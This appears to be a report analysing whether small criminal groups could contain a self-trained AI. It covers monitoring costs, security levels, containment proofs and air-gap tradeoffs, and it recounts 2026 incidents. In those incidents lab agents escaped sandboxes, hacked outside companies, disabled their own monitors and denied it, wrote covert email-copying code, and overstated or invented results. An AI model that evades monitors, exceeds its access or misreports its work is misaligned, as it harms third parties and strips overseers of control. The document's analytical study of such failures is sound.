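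Committed members may work much longer than forty hours a week. At sixty hours each, three people can monitor the system around the clock, although tired people miss more. The group needs even fewer people if it runs the system only while someone is watching. One person can cover forty hours a week, but the AI is then idle for three quarters of the time.

All this assumes that one person can keep up with the system's output. RAND mentions 100 tokens a second as a possible limit on what one user may draw from a language model. A token is about three quarters of a word, so that is about 4,500 words a minute. A person reads perhaps 250 words a minute, so following everything would take eighteen readers, most of whom would need to understand code. One person could check only a sample, which does little against a system that sabotages only the most important work.

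### Software monitors and who vouches for them

A small team can use software to do the monitoring. The simplest kind is a tripwire, which the AI might set off by accessing a certain file. Tripwires cost little and run continuously, but they catch only what somebody thought of beforehand. Babcock and colleagues add that the AI should not be able to remove them or inspect them in detail.

A broader monitor, which looks for anything unusual, raises false alarms that take time to check. Suppose the AI takes 50,000 small actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Checking the fifty false alarms at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours a day, so the group still loses a full-time member and needs someone else to cover weekends. If the AI tries something serious once a year, the member on duty must recognise one real alarm among some 18,000 false ones. The group can make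 the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful actions.

A second AI could review the alarms, but the group would need a reason to trust it. A copy of the first AI has the same goals and might hide what the first is doing. A weaker model that the group trained itself may not understand the activity it reviews, and its goals are also unknown.

A model released by a large company looks like a better choice, because many people outside the group have tested it. However, the company has probably trained it to refuse to help with crime, and most of what it would read for the group would be about crime. The group could train the refusals away, but experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that such training can change other behaviour too, which would weaken the group's main reason for trusting the model.

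Laboratories test their monitors by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches. A small group can do the same on a modest scale and should learn something from it. But the same person is likely to build the monitor and invent the tests, so the tests and the monitor will probably have the same blind spots. RAND's third security level calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding for such work. RAND also describes defences that rely on AI, including models that screen another model's inputs and outputs, as new and less reliable than most of its other measures.

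### Narrow deployment

Narrow deployment leaves less to monitor. If an AI only translates documents, an attempt to open a network connection is plainly wrong, and a simple rule can catch it. Security engineers call the principle least privilege: every person and program gets only the access its job requires. RAND includes it in its lowest security level. At the fourth level, every communication must fit one of a small set of well-understood patterns, and anything else raises an alert. Such a rule is practical only for a system that does few things.

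The operators must know in advance what each task needs. They also assume that a system can't use a small permission to do something large, and that assumption is much less safe for a general system than for an ordinary program. The captive engineer needs permission only to draw. An AI that may only write letters might still persuade someone who reads them, if it is clever enough.

Writing the first set of permissions might take a day or two. After that, every new job brings a request for more access, which somebody has to judge and later withdraw. At its third security level and above, RAND calls for permissions to expire unless they are renewed. At the fourth, it calls for the security team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse developers and managers. In a group of six, the person who should refuse a request is probably also the person waiting for the result.

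Narrow deployment also doesn't suit the tasks a group would train an AGI to do. Those tasks are long, varied and hard to specify, so nobody can write a short list of permissions for them. A group that only wanted translations would have no reason to train an AGI, because ordinary software translates well enough.

### What high security costs

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts in 2023 and 2024 and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of thief than the last. Each level includes the protections of those below it. An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed.

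| Level | Thieves it should usually stop | Security staff | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Possibly one person | None specified |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A qualified team on call day and night | None specified |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disloyal employees | At least two dozen, or 5% of all staff if that is more | 2 |
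| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 or more | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No separate figure, so at least as many as level 4 | 8 |

The table lists the two malicious groups as attackers. A gang of six would need a security team four times its size to defend its system at the level RAND thinks necessary against groups of its kind.

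The higher levels also take years. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet possible. The task force whose standard Thiergart and colleagues are drafting hopes to make level 5 available by 2028 or 2029. The standard's first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and organisation because nobody can add these quickly. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to RAND's follow-up study on protecting know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory at the upper levels could need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on its employees' travel, and some of the measures might take years to prepare.

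Level 2 is a more reasonable standard for a gang than defence against the best spies in the world, but money is only part of the difficulty of meeting it. RAND expects a level 2 organisation to have an accredited outside firm test its defences, to invite strangers to report flaws, and to tell the police about serious breaches. Even level 1 relies heavily on the guarded data centres of ordinary cloud companies. A group that has to stay hidden would be taking a serious risk with any of these.

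Being small does help limit access to the model. Some of the experts insisted that a laboratory can't protect a model unless it cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought this neither necessary nor feasible. A gang of six is already below that number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what they need to know, as the central principle for protecting know-how, and many clandestine groups already work that way. Compartmentalisation is less helpful for monitoring, because a member who hasn't been told the plan can't easily tell whether the AI is following it.

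### Keeping thieves out and keeping a system in

RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), not how to contain a model that is trying to escape. Some of its measures serve both purposes, including isolated networks, slow connections, least privilege and approval by two people. At level 4, it also recommends testing the defences by placing software next to the weights and having that software try to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat and say that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states, but their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

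Other defenses against weight theft work poorly for containment. Armed guards stop burglars, but a program can escape without physically passing them. Encrypting stored weights protects them from thieves but doesn't restrain a model that is already running. A thief also starts outside and must get through every layer of security to reach the weights, whereas the contained system starts inside, in daily contact with the people who control access. Operators can refuse to deal with thieves, but they built the AI to use what it produces.

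The opponents differ in strength as well. Thiergart and colleagues' level 5 attacker is comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. A contained AI with the skill of one good programmer is far weaker, and holding it should take far fewer than a hundred guards. A greatly superhuman AI might be stronger than the level 5 attacker. So RAND's staff numbers don't translate directly into the number of people a gang needs. They do suggest how quickly the staff required grows with the opponent's ability, from possibly one person at the first level to a hundred at the fourth. A group whose AI keeps improving would face a similar increase even if the group itself stayed the same size.

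### The proof that containment is impossible

If Alfonseca and colleagues are right that superintelligence cannot be contained, the number of people guarding it hardly matters. Their mathematical argument starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. People can still settle the question for many particular programs.

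Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker. For any program *R* and any input *D*, it correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.

Someone who wants to know whether a program *T* ever stops on an input *I* could use the harm checker to find out. They would write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so the checker's report would show whether *T* stops.

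The trick works for every *T* and every *I*, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no perfect harm checker exists.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the world, and could take at least one harmful action. They call such a machine containable if a control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. That strategy would need the perfect harm checker, so they conclude that no such strategy can exist.

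The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers arbitrary programs, but a team only has to contain the particular program it builds. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point by noting that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs inside itself. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes part of the mathematics too, namely how far Rice's theorem, a more general version of Turing's result, applies to traits such as being contained. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate methods, which would leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. A criminal group that already accepts the risk of prison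 could presumably accept that risk as well.

Their definition of containment is also stricter than a team needs in practice, because the strategy has to allow every harmless action. A box that blocks all harmful actions and many harmless ones would fail the definition but still contain the machine. The box also doesn't have to predict what happens inside it. Anyone can stop a program by cutting the power, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop on its own. If a machine can only print one of four letters, its keepers can ignore its inner workings and consider what each letter would lead them to do.

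None of this gives a small group a guarantee. CSER's reply depends partly on developers writing transparent code that they can reason about, but a large trained network isn't written line by line. CSER also warns that what a complex program will do may be very hard to predict in practice. The problems described earlier, such as flawed software and results nobody can check, don't depend on Turing's proof.

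### Where cheap containment is most plausible

Suppose a group has an AI about as capable as a competent programmer. The group runs it for an afternoon on an offline computer, with one member watching, and has it write a small program that the members can test on another offline machine. Then the group restores the first computer to its earlier state. One skilled person and a spare room might be enough. The AI has little time to study its surroundings, and the member can watch the whole run. If the result is bad, the test shows it, and the group has lost an afternoon.

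Each of these conditions rules out some of the work a group would want an AGI to do. Restoring the machine erases whatever the AI learned that day, which is a serious loss with a brain-like AGI that learns as it works. The fraud ring has plenty of jobs that fit into short runs, but most of them need an outside connection. The armed group could get translations and small programs, but hardly a plan that takes months to develop. The omnicidal cell's single project would not fit into short runs at all.

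The most important condition for containment is that the AI has modest capability. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable because people can verify every line of it. He is pessimistic about self-improving superintelligence, for which he regards restricted environments and tripwires as temporary measures at best. A small group's system would start somewhere between these extremes and, if Byrnes is right, might not stay there for long. The group could limit its AI by giving it less memory or slower hardware, but it would have to guess how much memory or speed is too much. It could also test the AI's abilities from time to time, but Babcock and colleagues (2016) noted that the tests that would show whether an AI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe, and that an AI that detects a test will probably try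 to pass it.

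## What containment failures at large AI laboratories imply for small groups

In 2026, several of the largest AI developers learned that systems they thought were confined had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The systems were agents, which are running copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Most of the break-ins that drew attention happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer gives a model hacking problems to solve to find out how dangerous it is.

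### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that should have had no internet access broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model the company never meant to release.

OpenAI had its first warning about seven weeks before it understood what was happening. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the routes it knew about and began rebuilding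 the affected service. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The rebuilt service was ready on 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and its staff connected the two events the next day. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

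OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew which service the agents were targeting and did not watch it more closely.

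The company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Under a new rule, staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

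### Anthropic, Google, Meta and a shared contractor

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to review its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases dated from April.

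The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that examines AI models for their developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which both companies believed. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, found all three cases by the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Several hundred rows of one victim's production data were exposed, and code from one model ran on fifteen outside systems. Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors, and it opened talks with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, about an independent review. It has since disclosed a fourth case.

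Google's case took longer to come out. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during another test run by Irregular, which did not tell Google until late July. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google informed the companies and the federal authorities, but did not disclose the incident publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Google explained this by saying that the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it recognised its mistake. Irregular says it has fixed all the problems it knows of. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google was one of the last big laboratories without a disclosed lapse when the story broke. Meta had already disclosed a similar break-in from a test that also involved Irregular.

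These cases are less independent than they look, because Anthropic, Google and Meta used the same contractor and their three failures may reflect how that company sets up tests. The cases are better evidence about detection, since two rich companies and a specialist firm went two months or more without noticing that a model had broken into somebody's systems, and found out only after a competitor's failure made the news.

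### The training run of 20 September

About a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, one of its agents reached the internet again, this time while training on an information-search task. It sent at least twenty questions to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France?" The harm was trivial, but OpenAI was slow to respond.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about twelve minutes after the agent's first successful question. A reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand roughly two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

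OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in under three months. The company says it will never resume training the model involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient and adds that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July.

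OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, with internet access barred. It had first set teams of its own agents to attack its defences. As quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, but that it found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had found.

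### Findings since October

The problems continued after training resumed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in early October two agents doing ordinary coding work for the company disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them, and that one then denied it. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*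 (2026).

OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's guess that the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

### From a laboratory to a gang

These companies had security staff, money and outside reviewers but still failed to contain their systems. A criminal group lacks most or all of those things. If those resources help at all, such a group would do worse at the same task.

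It is doubtful that small groups face the same containment task as large laboratories. Containing a few agents in a back room may be much easier than containing thousands in a data centre. If so, a small group might succeed with weaker safeguards than a laboratory needs, and the laboratories' failures may be poor evidence that small groups would fail too.

Still, some of what went wrong at OpenAI could happen almost anywhere. Its investigators found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and that training had rewarded some of this probing because it led to finished tasks. A group that trains its own system will also reward finished tasks. OpenAI found the pattern only when it reviewed its records after the attack, using staff and software that a small group would not have.

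The agents also tended to misbehave when stuck. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. This is a bad sign for the omnicidal cell, which needs its AI for one extremely difficult project. The armed group's AI would get stuck much less often on its translations.

### The number of agents

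A large laboratory runs so many agents that even a tiny failure rate will produce regular failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nobody can estimate one group's risk from either number without knowing how many agents were running.

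Anthropic's review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an armed group that gave its system one job a day would have about a 1.5% chance of such a run in a year, while a fraud ring with a thousand jobs a day could expect one about every 24 days. The estimate is crude, because four of the six runs came from the same faulty test and all six involved tasks that told the model to break into something. But it suggests that the objection holds only for groups that use their systems rarely.

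Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack, and they shared discoveries and divided the work among themselves. OpenAI thinks this also gave them abilities well beyond those of any single agent. A group that ran one agent at a time and wiped the machine after each job would avoid most of that danger, and would have far fewer records to read.

### Tests without safeguards

The laboratories had deliberately left off some of their protections. Gold explains in *What went wrong* that companies often remove a model's safety restrictions during tests to see everything it can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked its surroundings in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

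So the July cases do not show the laboratories' full defences failing. But many of the missing safeguards exist to stop a model from attacking computers or deceiving people, so a fraud ring would have to remove them too. Written instructions restrain a model only if it tends to follow them, so part of the hundredfold improvement probably depends on alignment, which the group does not have.

Missing safeguards cannot explain all the later incidents either. On 20 September, the monitoring was on and the agent was not taking a hacking test. The October agents were writing ordinary code.

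### Faulty settings and offline machines

Several failures began with a network setup mistake. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, somebody left a connection open in Google's test, and OpenAI attributed the September case to a configuration error. Even in July, the confined agents had a limited connection that let them install software. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that companies should isolate test models more aggressively, even if engineers have to travel to a data centre to plug in.

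Using a computer with no network connection would very probably have prevented every break-in described here. This is the strongest of the objections, and a small group may find it easier than a laboratory to keep its AI offline, because one person can see that a single machine has no cable attached, a check that is impossible with a rented cloud.

The advantage lasts only as long as the machine stays offline. OpenAI opened its limited connection because agents needed software to do their work, and a gang's programmers will have the same need. An offline machine still has people around it, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had used social engineering (manipulating people) to get results. The fraud ring does its business online, so the objection doesn't apply to most of its work.

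### Weaker systems

A small group's AI might be less capable than OpenAI's. In July the strongest model involved did most of the damage, which suggests that a weaker one would have been easier to contain.

Anthropic's cases, by contrast, show that a model needs no exceptional skill to do harm when it is poorly contained. The models used only basic techniques. The oldest of the three carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Hindustan Times also describes ROME, an agent model from researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba, which attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining as early as December 2025.

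A group whose system is weaker than the models of 2026 may well be able to contain it, but that system is not the AGI that the group set out to train. If Byrnes is right about how quickly a brain-like AGI would improve, it would not stay weak for long. Language models available to small groups would not stay weak for long either, since OpenAI expects openly available ones to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

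### What is left of the inference

A small group would not necessarily do worse than a laboratory at containment. An armed group that keeps one modest system offline and gives it one job a day might well suffer fewer breaches than OpenAI did, because it attempts much less.

For a group that connects its system and uses it heavily, the inference from large laboratories holds up well. Such a group takes on a smaller version of the laboratories' job, with most of the same sources of failure and a fraction of the staff. It would probably also take longer to notice a breach. At OpenAI, one team saw the trouble in May and another dealt with its effects in July without grasping the whole problem. A group of six would avoid that communication problem, but the person who set up the network would usually also be the one checking it. Hardware is a smaller obstacle than staffing. If monitoring adds 20%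 to the computing, a group with ten GPUs needs two more, but people who can answer an alert within half an hour at any time of day are much harder to find.

Even careful groups could be wrong about their containment boundaries, as the laboratories sometimes were. From April to July, Anthropic falsely believed that its tests were offline because it relied on another company's setup without checking it. A gang that buys a used server from a stranger, or lets one member handle all the wiring, relies on someone else's work in the same way.

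The models' own restraint also limited the harm. By Google's account, its model stopped whenever it recognised a real company. One of Anthropic's did the same, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a few even tried to prevent the transfer of private data. This restraint was unreliable, since Anthropic's older model kept going and most of the damage at Hugging Face happened anyway. But it came from the models' training, and it worked after containment had failed. A group that uses containment instead of alignment cannot count on similar restraint.

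### Pausing, investigating and warning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the year's incidents "significant loss of control events". The laboratories recovered because they still owned the machines the agents ran on and could shut the agents down once they understood the problem. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model behind the July attack. These incidents don't show what a developer could do about a copy running on machines it doesn't own.

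Criminal groups are better at stopping a system than at any other part of recovery. If the system runs on one machine in one room, somebody can unplug it in seconds, so a failed automatic stop won't keep it running for another two and a half hours. Keeping it off is harder, though the armed group can do so for a month between attacks without much loss. While the system is off, the fraud ring loses income every day and the omnicidal cell uses up its savings. OpenAI could absorb two pauses because it had other products to sell, and it still complained of the cost.

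A pause is of little use unless somebody finds out what went wrong. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of the July attack, and asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their analysis was 91 pages long, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses for OpenAI to repair.

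A gang cannot show its records to outside investigators, because the records would be evidence against it. Whoever built the container would have to do most of the investigation. That person could have an AI look for weaknesses, as OpenAI did, and could often confirm the ones it reported easily. But if the group used its own unaligned system, it could not tell whether the system had left out the weakness most useful for escaping. The group could also read what the laboratories publish about their failures, which is free and would help with common mistakes, but not with faults specific to its own equipment.

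Warning victims is hardest of all. OpenAI told Hugging Face directly, and by late October had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Organisations that know about a break-in can replace stolen passwords and shut the intruder out. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing wrong, so without a warning they might have left the way in open.

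A gang could send an anonymous tip, but a useful tip would need details that might also lead the police to the sender. A fraud ring whose AI had broken into a stranger's network would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would an armed group preparing an attack. The omnicidal cell would not care about the victim. In each case the AI would keep whatever access it had gained outside the box. If it had left a copy of itself there, switching it off on the group's own machines would not end that access.

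## The conflict between an air gap and use in cyberattacks or online crime

A group can switch off an AI on its own machines but not a copy on a stranger's, so it has good reason to keep the AI off every network. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest form of this isolation, in which developers create an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak, watch it there, and decide whether to let it into ours. He concluded that such a world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful to people only if it affects them. They must at least observe it, and once they do, information has left the simulated world and begun to influence them.

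Chalmers added that information about people must not get in either. A highly intelligent system that could read human texts might learn enough psychology to get itself released, so its designers would have to keep such texts from it and hide any sign that its world had a designer. A criminal group couldn't follow this rule, because its AI can't help defraud or attack people without information about them, their language and the organisations they deal with.

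He still thought the method was worth using on early systems not far beyond human intelligence. Developers could study such a system, slow it down if they disliked what they saw, and otherwise open the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication and later allowing direct connections. A gang could follow the same stages, but a system's good behavior in isolation would be a poor reason to open the next barrier.

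A less strict design, which researchers call an oracle, lets the AI answer questions and do nothing else. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Its answers are useful only if people act on them, so it can still affect the outside world.

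Byrnes describes the general problem as a dial with safety at one end and capability at the other. Giving an AGI unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers lets it do more, but also lets an alignment failure become an irreversible disaster more quickly. Reducing human involvement carries the same tradeoff, since an AGI gets more done if it carries out plans without waiting for anyone to understand them. Byrnes thinks such tradeoffs are inevitable and expects some ambitious, competitive or desperate people to choose capability.

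One of his dials sets how strictly an AGI follows laws and customs. A lawful company can set it near the safe end and lose only some effective but questionable actions, while a criminal group can't because its system is meant to break the law.

Byrnes measures the disadvantage of a safe setting by how much extra time, money or computing a safe AI would need to match an unsafe one. The disadvantage is infinite if no amount would be enough. By this measure, an air gap is an infinite disadvantage for an AI that has to act directly on an outside computer, because more computing can't replace a missing network connection. The disadvantage becomes finite again if people do the work on outside computers themselves, and it then consists mostly of their time.

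### Giving up the gap, the use or the speed

Online crime targets computers and people outside the group, and an air gap stops the AI from reaching either. A group therefore cannot keep the AI behind an air gap and also use it to commit online crime at machine speed.

A group can keep the air gap and give up online crime, using the AI for work that it can do quickly and that stays in the room, such as translations, accounts and plans. It can also keep the gap and commit online crime more slowly, with members typing, sending and reading on the AI's behalf. Or it can connect the AI to the network and rely on a sandbox, monitoring and whatever permission restrictions still allow the crime.

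The fraud ring might hope to avoid the choice by connecting its AI for an hour a day and unplugging it afterwards, but an hour could be long enough for the AI to copy itself to another computer. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would send 10 gigabytes, the lower of Byrnes's guesses for what an adult brain stores, in a little over 13 minutes. Sending 100 gigabytes would take about two and a quarter hours, so the transfer would finish on the third day if the system could resume where it had stopped. A part-time air gap reduces the hours in which something can go wrong, but the risk still grows with repeated use.

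Equipment that lets data travel in only one direction would be a better compromise for some work. It could bring the AI constant news while letting nothing out by cable. The armed group might find that useful, but the fraud ring would gain little because its business depends on what it sends to strangers.

### How much contact each use needs

Not every criminal use of an AI requires the same amount of contact with the outside world.

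| Use | What the AI does | What members do | Air gap possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions | Decide, and act in their own way | Yes |
| Drafts | Writes letters, documents or programs | Send the letters or run the programs | Yes |
| Supervised action | Operates outside systems | Approve its steps | No |
| Independent action | Pursues a goal on outside systems until it is finished | Set the goal and read the results | No |

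Using an air-gapped AI's drafts is riskier than following its advice. A draft goes out as the AI wrote it, so a stranger reads the AI's sentences or a connected computer runs its code. When a member follows advice, the member writes the words that reach the outside world.

The armed group could get much of what it wants from advice and drafts, since its members do most of their work in person. If it decided to attack computers instead of physical targets, it would face the same choice as the fraud ring, but its political aim doesn't require such attacks.

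Members of the fraud ring already know their trade, so advice from the system would add little. Drafts would help more, since a member could use them to hold several conversations in a language he barely speaks. But the ring wants volume, and it gets the most when the system acts on its own. Limiting the system to drafts would reduce the ring's income, and limiting it to advice would reduce it further. The ring therefore has a motive to connect the system, one the armed group mostly lacks.

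Whether an air gap conflicts with the omnicidal cell's plans depends on its project. Its members might begin by using the AI for advice and keep it offline with more discipline than either of the larger groups, because they have no daily business to run. But if the project needs more work than five people can do, the cell can't recruit, so it must either give up that part of the project or let the AI do it over a network. By then its savings may be running out, and using the AI may be the only way to get more work done without trusting another person.

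### How one state-linked group divided the work

A 2025 case provides some evidence of how attackers use AI when nothing keeps them from connecting it to outside networks. In September, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that targeted roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. Unlike the small groups this report considers, GTG-1002 had plenty of resources and used a company's model, Claude, rather than one it had trained itself.

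Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the practical work. People contributed an estimated 10 to 20% of the total effort, mainly by choosing targets and approving Claude's work at important points. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six of these points in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and people spent five to twenty minutes on it.

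The operation was nominally supervised, because people approved the important steps, but Claude acted independently for hours between approvals. The operators mostly reviewed Claude's own findings and recommendations. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. They could find many of these errors by trying to use what Claude said it had obtained. An AI that hid something it had done would be much harder to catch this way.

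The attackers would have lost most of their speed if they had supervised Claude more closely. A member who approves one action a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, and even at two a second it would make 480 in four minutes. Slowing the machine down, as Chalmers suggests, would let the member keep up, but the machine would then work only about as fast as the member does.

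GTG-1002 had no particular reason to fear Claude. The group hadn't trained the model and couldn't lose the only copy, and Claude's developer had trained it extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. A gang that feared its own AI might be more careful. It would also need to be more careful, because nobody outside could step in as Anthropic did when it banned the attackers' accounts.

Other attackers have since adopted much the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, finds it in every class of actor the company investigated in cyber operations, from state services to criminals after money and people acting alone. In most of those operations, the AI did the work itself or coordinated other AI agents, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic chose these cases because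 they were notable, so they don't show what the typical criminal does. They do suggest that criminals who can connect an AI to the internet, and who care about speed, readily stop supervising each step.

Speed also matters because defenders react. One of the criminal groups in the 2026 cases went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. An attacker who needed four days for the same work would give the victim's staff that long to notice.

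### People as carriers across the gap

A group can use an offline AI against the outside world by copying its messages onto a portable drive, sending them from another computer, and bringing the replies back the same way. Because the AI has no network connection, it can't search for flaws in outside systems on its own or copy itself anywhere unless somebody carries the copy. This is the best way for a group to combine an air gap with cyberattacks or online crime, and it works well for slow tasks.

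Suppose a group member needs ten minutes to copy the AI's message, read it, send it from the other computer and bring back a prompt reply. A connected AI might need one second for the same exchange. If a job takes 200 exchanges, and each depends on the previous reply, the connected AI finishes in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The group member takes 33 hours and 20 minutes, or more than four working days. The total delay is the number of exchanges multiplied by the extra time each one takes. A second carrier doesn't speed up such a job, because nobody can deliver the next message before the last reply has arrived.

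The ten-minute delay for each answer would hardly affect the armed group. Twenty questions a day would occupy one member for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and each wait is short compared with the months it takes to prepare a plan.

On a first estimate, the fraud ring's thirty people appear to be far too few. A thousand jobs a day with ten messages each make 10,000 exchanges. At ten minutes each, these would take about 1,670 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts.

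But the ring's jobs don't depend on one another, so a member can carry many messages at once. One trip an hour might take ten minutes however many messages are on the drive, so carrying them would be a part-time job. Each stranger would wait up to an hour for a reply, which is too long for live conversation but normal in correspondence.

At half a minute per message, reading 10,000 messages a day would take 83 hours, so the ring would need more than ten full-time readers, a third of its members. If nobody read the messages, one person with a portable drive could handle the whole day's traffic, and the AI would still have no network connection. But the AI would then be sending strangers 10,000 messages a day that no member had read, and receiving their replies. The air gap would still stop the AI from copying itself out, but the ring would have lost most of its control over what the AI does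 to other people.

This arrangement still offers some protection. An AI that can reach the world only through an hourly delivery has far less opportunity to act than one with a live connection. A member who becomes suspicious can also stop making the deliveries, though whether he becomes suspicious depends on what he can see.

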